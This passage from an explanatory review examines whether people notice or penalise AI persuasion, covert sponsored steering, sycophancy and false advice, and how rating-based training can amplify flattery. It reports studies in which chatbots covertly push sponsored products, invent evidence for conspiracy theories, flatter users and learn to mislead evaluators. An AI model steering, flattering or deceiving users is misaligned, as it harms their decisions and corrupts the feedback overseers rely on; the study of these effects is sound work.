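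After the task, the researchers asked people whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Anyone who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those products that were sponsored, so someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. Anyone who said no scored zero.

A low average could therefore mean that few people noticed anything, or that many did but named the wrong books. With the persuading chatbot, only 22.3% of people reported any steering, but 80% of the products they named were sponsored, so most people who noticed the steering could evidently say what the chatbot was pushing. Multiplying the two figures gives the score of 17.9%.

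### How many of the steered readers noticed

Readers chose a sponsored book 34 percentage points more often with the persuading chatbot than with the neutral one, so at least 34 in every 100 chose one because of the persuasion. Only about 22 in 100 reported any steering. Even if all of those reports came from readers whose choice had changed, about 12 of the 34 would have failed to notice the steering or not reported it.

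The true number is probably higher, because some people report being steered whether or not the shop steers them. The detection scores imply that about 12% of people using the search engine and 10% of those using the neutral chatbot said they had noticed steering. When they named the products, they did little better than guessing. The persuasion therefore added only about 12 or 13 reports per 100 people to the roughly 10 expected without it.

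The survey also gave people a hint by asking directly about bias. A thumbs-down button has no specific question attached, so it would probably have detected less bias.

However, the question may have missed some people who had noticed. The labelled version scored only 35.1%, although everyone who used it had received a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, people may not call it bias when a shop openly promotes something, in which case some of those who scored zero knew what the chatbot was doing.

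Labels had at most a modest effect on what people chose. The 5.7-point difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions could be due to chance, but with groups this small, the labels might also have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the labelled version ran about three weeks later, with newly recruited participants. *Just the Facts*, a 2026 study on persuasion about conspiracy theories, also found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

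The covert chatbot's influence, which Salvi and colleagues call nearly invisible, was harder to spot than that of the version that made no attempt to hide, but it was also much weaker. The covert chatbot raised sponsored choices by about 14 points over the neutral chatbot, compared with 34 for the open version. Of the people who used the covert chatbot, 14.6% reported any steering, against a background rate of 10%. For each report above that rate, the covert and open versions had each changed the choices of just under three readers. The covert chatbot's ratio is very rough because it depends on a difference of only five points between two groups, but it suggests that this chatbot drew fewer reports largely because it had less influence.

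### Faint praise for the other books

The researchers had three AI models classify the persuasion tactics the chatbots used in each book description, after checking the method against human judgments. The persuading chatbot almost always praised the sponsored book in superlatives. It also tended to link that book to the reader's tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about it than about the others.

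How the chatbots described the other books seems to have mattered more. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached more caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves in response to each conversation, so the correlation doesn't prove that the tactics worked. Readers who already leaned towards the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say less about the others.

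If faint praise does work, it would help explain why so few people reported being steered. Readers can recognise a gushing description of a novel as a sales pitch, but a dull one just makes the novel seem dull.

### What readers did when they found out

At the end of the task, people could keep their book or swap it for a $1 bonus. In each of the five versions, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points with each of the three persuading chatbots, 3 points with the neutral chatbot and 1 point with search.

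The five-point fall amounts to roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book. The share was probably higher among those who had chosen a sponsored book, because people who had chosen other books had less to reconsider. The fall was just as large with the labelled chatbot. Learning that they had taken part in a study of AI persuasion evidently mattered more to some people than the labels had.

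Most people kept the book they had chosen rather than exchange it for a dollar. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, but the test doesn't establish this, because people couldn't exchange the book for the one they would have chosen without the chatbot. A reader who would have preferred a different novel, and resented the steering, might still have kept a book costing around $7 rather than take $1.

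The debriefing shows that some people mind being influenced in ways they hadn't reported. At least some of those who gave up their book had presumably said a few minutes earlier that they hadn't noticed any steering. An overseer who collected feedback only at the end of the shopping session would have counted them as satisfied.

### Finishing other people's sentences

An AI system can also influence people without recommending anything. For example, a writing assistant's suggestions for continuing a sentence can favour one side of an issue. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this by having people write about whether social media is good for society using an assistant that favoured one answer. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) summarises the effect of such opinionated assistance as a shift in both the views people express in their text and the attitudes they hold afterwards.

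Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with more experiments on biased writing assistants. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such assistants change users' attitudes without their awareness.

A writer might not notice that an AI assistant's suggestions are one-sided, or might notice but believe the suggestions had no effect. A survey needs to ask about both the bias and the influence, because a person who calls the assistant biased may still deny that it influenced them, as many people do with advertising.

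This kind of influence is likely to be hard to notice because the writer accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion, so the finished text feels like their own. Writing an essay can shift the writer's opinion, as it did for Bem and McConnell's students, but those students knew they were arguing for the other side. Someone using a writing assistant thinks they are getting help with their own argument. *When History Overrides Intent* also cites research in which users saw some of a chatbot's manipulative behaviour as ordinary assistance.

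### When people do feel the influence

Several experiments from 2026 found that people's reports carry some information about influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three drug company stocks as investments, discuss them with an AI adviser, and rank them again. The stocks were about equally attractive, and the adviser argued for an order the researchers had fixed in advance. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the adviser framed its arguments to suit their values and circumstances but kept the recommendation and evidence the same.

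This personalisation raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and moved rankings further towards the adviser's. People who received personalised arguments also said they felt more influenced. Because the researchers assigned personalisation at random, this difference shows that people felt more influenced, on average, when the influence was greater. Their ratings of the advice's quality and trustworthiness were not detectably higher. A developer who asked only about quality would therefore have missed a change that was detectable by asking about influence.

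However, these participants could easily see whether they had changed their minds, because they had written down a ranking just before the conversation and made another just after it. Most users who drift towards a chatbot's opinion over several weeks have no such record.

A much smaller experiment also found that felt and actual influence rose together. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state of mind and adapt to it. In the two conversations before the researchers disclosed this, people rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, people's opinions moved towards the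 chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of the 46 ordinary ones.

With only 24 people, the size of these effects is very uncertain, and it is unclear what people were responding to. The adaptive chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which alone may have made it seem more persuasive. After the disclosure, the persuasiveness ratings dropped sharply but opinions moved about as much as before. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, people may have been reacting to their third and fourth debates in a row, so this result is weak evidence against relying on such ratings. One participant said that even after learning about the sensing, they couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

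Frantzi and colleagues found less connection between the two. They asked 616 British participants to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then spoke aloud with an AI model for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without talking to it. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, in others that it had gone too far, and in the rest they gave it no position.

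Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved almost a full point towards that view. Those who heard the opposite moved 0.4 points the other way. The model without a position also moved people 0.4 points towards "not far enough". But participants rated the three versions about equally persuasive. Groups of about 150 could have been too small to detect a modest difference in ratings, but there was no sign that people found the most influential version the most persuasive.

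People rated conversations as more persuasive when the model was sycophantic, although their opinions changed no more than in other conversations. This comparison is weak, because only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy and the researchers hadn't assigned sycophancy at random. The result for the model without a position is more troubling, because nobody had told it to persuade anyone and users who looked for a motive to persuade them would have found none.

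### What "I learned a lot" can reveal

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking correlation between a self-report and influence. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to support and sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

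The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, such as giving information, stirring emotion or helping people plan how they would act. Afterwards, people rated how much they had learned. Strategies with higher ratings also tended to increase support for the petition more, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation between the ratings and signing was −0.16. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlations were 0.87 and −0.15.

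These correlations are between group averages, so they don't show that the individuals who reported learning were the ones who changed their minds. Within a single strategy, the people whose views changed most could have reported learning the least without changing the correlation across strategies.

A developer could still use such averages to compare two versions of a chatbot, since a version that scores unusually high on learning may be shifting attitudes more. But a high score wouldn't show whether the influence was harmful, since people can feel they have learned something from a falsehood.

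The lack of a correlation between people's reports and signing is uncertain, because with only eight strategies the result is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, adding between 16 and 24 percentage points, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But the strategy that relied on information about the issue changed attitudes the most and increased signatures the least. If people can act without feeling that they have learned anything, asking them whether they learned something won't identify the conversations that moved them to act.

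Other questions might better show whether people notice influence. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect, such as an emotional response. Groups generally scored highest on the effect targeted by the strategy the model had used on them. So on average, people could report something about how the model had influenced them, at least when the survey named the possible effects.

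### Eight weeks of covert argument

Experiments like these pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose, which may hardly come up in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) studied 3,160 people who were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One randomly chosen group had a version that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another group had an unmodified chatbot. A third had the unmodified chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

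Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. We can't tell from the results how many people noticed the covert arguments, so the effect may have been small because people missed the persuasion or because they saw it and resisted.

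The average also includes people who may never have raised the subject. If only one participant in ten had raised it, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of about 0.34 among those who did, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. The average is still the relevant figure for a whole population, though. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

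In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effects of AI persuasion should already be visible in the world, because political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to AI models that out-persuade expert humans in experiments. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. This is a fair argument against huge effects but a weaker one against small effects, which would be hard to detect without a control group even if they were common.

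The bookshop results look very different, since even the covert chatbot moved about 14 readers in 100 within minutes. But those readers mostly had no settled opinion about the books and depended on the chatbot to describe them. The people in the field experiment already had a view on the policy and could discuss whatever they liked. Covert influence is probably strongest where people have asked for advice and have little other information.

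A shift of one percentage point would be nearly impossible to detect by asking users. If everyone moved very slightly, each person's change would be smaller than the normal day-to-day variation in how people answer the same question. If instead 1% of users changed sides, that would be 100,000 people out of ten million, but the other 99% could truthfully report that nothing had happened.

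## Do people rate an AI lower when it has flattered, steered or misled them?

Thumbs-up ratings could help an overseer detect harmful influence without asking users about it, if people like a chatbot less after it has misled them. This could work even when they can't say why they like it less. Their ratings will depend on how the influence feels. Some influence annoys people, some passes unnoticed, and some is pleasant because it feels like support or good advice.

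These reactions can pull an average rating in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot starts flattering its users. Everyone enjoys the answers more and rates them p points higher, but a share n of users also notice the flattery, mind it, and take off c points. The average rating changes by

p − n × c

If influence raises every user's rating by 0.5 points, but the 20% who notice it object strongly and each take off 2 points, the average still rises by 0.1 points. If users neither notice nor enjoy the influence, the average stays the same. In the bookshop experiment, for example, readers whom a chatbot had steered towards sponsored books were about as willing to keep their book as readers who had used a plain search engine.

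### An adviser that is always wrong

False advice is easiest to study with questions that have a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, including whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students, always wrong for others, and right half the time for the rest. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the answers.

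In the first four conversations, every version of the model agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not prefer one version for taking their side more often. In the fifth, the model always disagreed.

| Measure | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Students who learned the answers* | | |
| Would follow its advice in a real situation (1–7) | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| How often it said incorrect things (1–7) | 3.0 | 5.6 |
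| Persuaded in the fifth conversation | 95% | 61% |
| *Students who did not* | | |
| Would follow its advice in a real situation (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| How often it said incorrect things (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Persuaded in the fifth conversation | 90% | 89% |

Students who learned the answers rated the inaccurate model much lower. Among those who didn't, the 0.6-point gap on the first measure could be due to chance. These students suspected the inaccurate model of making more mistakes, but it persuaded them as often as the accurate one did. In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to learn the answers or not. Again, only those who learned them rated the accurate model clearly higher for reliability and likeability.

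People don't always rate a model much lower, even when its errors are visible. In the first experiment, students rated the model that was wrong half the time at 3.9, almost as high as the one that was always right. In a later experiment with a newer model, the gap was much larger (4.0 against 5.4).

The students were also poor at telling why a model was wrong. Those who had seen the always-wrong model fail rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that it had been told to argue for a wrong answer at 5.9. An overseer reading such ratings would learn that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was ignorance or deception.

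Most chatbot users are like the students who never learned the answers, because they usually ask about things they don't already know. A programmer finds out within seconds if the code won't run, but someone who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for twenty years, long after rating the answer.

### Taking the user's side

Flattery differs from a simple factual error because people may enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how common flattery is when people ask AI for personal advice. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of disputes in which Reddit voters had blamed the user. In a case described in The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins.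 The top-voted human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The team then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator, imagined being the narrator, and read an AI's verdict. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. GPT-4o was instructed to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and justified (the flattering version) or as unreasonable and unjustified (the critical version).

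The table compares the flattering AI with the critical one. The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's behaviour.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
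| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People evidently didn't mark the AI down for making them less willing to apologise. They may not have recognised the flattery. In their written comments, they called the flattering AI objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the critical one. The flattering AI was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which users could easily miss. Its higher ratings for competence may be a halo effect, since taking someone's side in a quarrel is poor evidence of competence.

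However, both versions were one-sided, and Cheng and colleagues gave no group balanced advice. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of an AI that found fault with them, and a balanced answer might have scored as well as the flattering one. We also don't know who was right in the conflicts people brought from their own lives, so the critical AI may have made some people more willing to apologise when they had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoid this second problem, because outsiders had already judged them.

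The later journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. It too found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports the best evidence that people don't always reward flattery. In the experiment, 1,500 people received AI advice on decisions in 30 moral and non-moral settings. The AI was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and favouring considerations that supported what the person was already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their first inclination, contrary to the vast majority of experts' predictions. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic advice.

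The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that told people they had behaved badly. Schwardmann's experiment started with an AI that was about as sycophantic as other leading models and also gave informative advice. People could easily prefer praise to condemnation without wanting more praise than they already get. If so, ratings would discourage an AI from telling users they are wrong, but wouldn't push it towards ever more flattery.

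Flattery may also make other kinds of influence work better. Jones and colleagues found that, among students who disagreed with the model, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the model's first message flattered the student. They controlled for whether the student had opened by arguing, but the model's flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

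An AI can also please people while telling them false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which GPT-4o corrected its false claims.

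The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. A fact-checking system judged 26.5% of the model's main factual claims false when it argued for a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one.

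People still preferred the model that argued for the theory. They rated its arguments stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and found it more collaborative. They also said it told them more that they hadn't heard before (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1), and their trust in AI in general rose more. Costello and colleagues found the same preferences for arguments, new information and tone when they repeated the experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o.

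Even when asked directly about bias, people in both experiments rated the two models about equally biased, though one had argued for theories that were nearly all false.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have found the model more collaborative when it argued for the theory because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model was supporting their judgment rather than challenging it. The high scores for new information may simply reflect that the model invented facts, which people could not have heard before. Asking users how much they learned could therefore reward an AI for making things up.

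These preferences may not hold for every AI. In an analysis that pooled all four experiments, people gave higher overall ratings to models that argued against the conspiracy theory, and the paper doesn't explain why this conflicts with its earlier results. The fourth experiment used four newer models, including one that mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories.

A user who looked up each claim might still have found no reason to rate the model lower. In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims. It then refused more often to argue for a theory, and only 5.9% of its claims for a theory were false. It still raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

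### Thumbs on real conversations

People in these experiments were paid to talk to an AI, and all of them were then asked for ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

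For example, Claude confirmed some users' suspicions that relatives and intelligence agencies were plotting against them. It told others that their partners were toxic and that they should leave. It also wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. The researchers couldn't observe users' values directly, so they mainly classified whether a conversation had the potential to do this kind of harm.

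The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of harm. In a test, over 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's grade, which is a fairly lenient standard with only four levels.

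The most common serious problem was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues compared ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to a higher share of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than of conversations overall. This was true for all three kinds of harm and was similar across subjects.

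The researchers also looked for signs in the conversations that harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above average where users had come to believe something false. It was well below average where they had taken on a moral judgment that wasn't their own, or had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

Users' ratings of harmful advice seem to depend more on whether they regret acting on it than on whether they acted. Some of the users with false beliefs had also acted, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most of them went on believing. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the AI model often identified actions against a user's values from expressions of regret such as "it wasn't me". A user who acted on the advice, regretted it and never returned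 to the conversation would not be in that group.

### Who clicks

Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from the rest in how they feel about the chatbot, how much they use it and what they use it for. In an invented example, 1,000 people get bad advice about a quarrel; 600 stay pleased with it and 400 come to regret following it. If 5% of the pleased users click thumbs-up at the time and 1% of the regretful users come back to click thumbs-down, the developer sees 30 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down. That is 88% approval, although only 60% of the users stayed pleased.

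Selection can also work the other way, since an angry user may be more likely to leave a rating than a contented one. Sharma and colleagues note that problems may be overrepresented in rated conversations. They also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell why. Perhaps models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer users left ratings to complain about them. Potentially harmful conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if Claude's behaviour hadn't changed.

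The high share of thumbs-up for these conversations could therefore have other causes. People who ask an AI to confirm their suspicions may be generous raters whatever it tells them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and Costello and colleagues avoid this problem because they assigned the AI's behaviour at random and didn't depend on who chose to leave a rating. They still found that people often gave better ratings to an AI that took their side or supported what they half believed, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

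### What a rating can catch

Users rate an AI lower when it is unhelpful or when they discover its mistakes. They also react badly to manipulation they recognise. For example, people felt less warmly towards a campaign chatbot after reading its instructions to persuade them.

But people sometimes mark down things that are not harmful. The campaign chatbot influenced the people who marked it down less than it influenced anyone else. Users rarely reward refusals, even appropriate ones. And a person who has behaved badly may need to hear that they owe someone an apology.

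A woman might ask a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and several kinds of bad answer could lead her to invest. If the chatbot keeps pressing her to decide tonight, she may feel pushed and click thumbs-down. If it leaves out the risk that the restaurant will fail, the answer reads like ordinary advice, and she will rate it on whether it was clear and quick. If it tells her that she has a rare instinct for business, she may rate it higher than an honest answer. If the restaurant closes two years later, she might want to change her rating, but she is unlikely to go back and find the conversation.

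## What does a model learn from ratings by people who miss its influence?

Developers train new models on ratings, so mistakes in the ratings can affect how the next model behaves. Raters' errors largely cancel out when they go in different directions, but if something pushes all the raters the same way, collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

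Suppose that careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time. Real raters are sometimes tired or click the wrong button, so a random share e of the labels records the opposite of what the rater thought. If p is the true preference for A, the share of labels that favour A will be

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Answer A still wins, though less clearly than it should, and it would win at any error rate below 50%. The developer just needs more labels. Out of 1,000, about 620 would favour A, and chance would almost never bring that below 500.

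Influence that raters don't notice can lead a reward model to score the worse answer higher. Suppose a flattering answer is worth 0.3 less to the user than an honest one on the reward model's scale, perhaps because it leaves out a warning. If raters judged both answers on their worth, the flattering one would win about 43% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. But if the flattery makes every rater like the answer 0.7 more without noticing, its measured reward is 0.4 higher than the honest answer's, and it wins 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, of comparisons.

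Collecting more labels doesn't help, because new raters are influenced in the same way as earlier ones. Testing the reward model on fresh labels from similar people won't reveal the problem either. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, the model will predict that rate and the fresh labels will match it.

### From 1% of answers to 97%

A lead of 60 to 40 sounds modest, but training can turn it into something close to a monopoly. How far it goes depends on the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, written here as b. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

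new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results of the multiplication have to be scaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. A large b keeps the model close to where it started. With a small b, even a slight advantage in reward leads to a big change in behaviour.

In the example, if 1% of the starting model's answers are flattering and the other 99% are honest, then with b = 0.1 the lead of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, so about 36% of the trained model's answers are flattering.

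| b | Odds of a flattering answer multiplied by | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 97% |

All three rows come from the same raters with the same mild preference. If the raters had judged the answers on merit, training with b = 0.1 would have cut flattering answers to about one in 2,000.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and real answers of one type don't all get the same score. This variation in scores can make things worse. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the result under strong training, even when answers of that type score badly on average. Suppose honest answers all score 0, while 99 in 100 flattering answers score −0.3 and the other is charming enough to score 1. The flattering answers average −0.29, so a developer who compared averages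 would expect training to get rid of them. With b = 0.1, the formula instead raises their share from 1% to 69%, and nearly all of these are the charming kind.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

To test whether real reward models have this kind of tilt, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions, for example by having the user guess an incorrect answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

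The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, as a simple stand-in for training. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less on the others. The reward model favoured the truth on most questions, which is a point in favour of human ratings, but it favoured agreeing with the mistake on the other 30–40%.

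The bias is towards whatever the user thinks, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing questions won't remove it. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, ratings should be most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

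### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose raters missed 91% of swapped answers, also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two kinds of reward model on the data, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion.

As the share of reversed labels rose, the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer shrank. It halved at about 16% reversed labels in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. The formula for random errors gives a similar figure, about 24%, for a pair on which raters split 70 to 30.

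Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were. Such a small drop can hide bigger changes. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, the correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

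When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the closest calls, the signal nearly vanished, but reversing the 30% on the clearest cases left it largely intact. Close calls are also where a little charm is most likely to decide a rater's choice.

In a final test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. A model trained with half the labels reversed, which makes them pure noise, did no better than random picking. Yet the scores it gave its own picks rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from. This is bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of four even if the scores are meaningless, but it should worry a developer who measures progress by reward.

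Wu chose the error rates rather than estimating how often real raters get a label wrong. The main experiment also concerns random errors, which are the milder kind. An influence that all raters share might not lower measured accuracy at all, because it would skew the reward model's test labels in the same direction as its training labels.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Reversing a label assumes that there was a right one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings don't reflect a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Such people have no real opinion and answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings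 to mind.

Ratings used for AI can be inconsistent too. In one public dataset, the same rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated how harmful requests were on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. Those are extreme cases, but across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

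Such errors don't cancel out as random ones would, because the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Screening out inconsistent raters in advance would be difficult, because neither demographic nor psychological measures predicted who they would be.

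The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, though. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models. They also consider inattention as a simpler explanation for the inconsistency, but say the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

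Raters without an opinion are a particular problem for an overseer. They should be easy to influence, and they have little chance of noticing the influence because they have no earlier view to compare with the new one. Checking ratings for consistency won't catch it either, because a rater who falls for the same flattery every time will rate consistently.

### Two experiments from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to show that training can make a model more misleading, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems, then paid people to check the results. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

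Training made people approve the models' work more often but hardly made the work more correct. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

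Later work has undercut much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code had cut the stories so short that, in more than 85% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story. They fixed both faults in one version of the story task and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study the reward had risen with no gain in accuracy. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

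Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming models, though the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. Still, the figures from 2024 are not a fair estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The re-examination illustrates how much depends on whether the judge can check the facts, because a reward model that isn't given the story can only reward an answer for sounding right.

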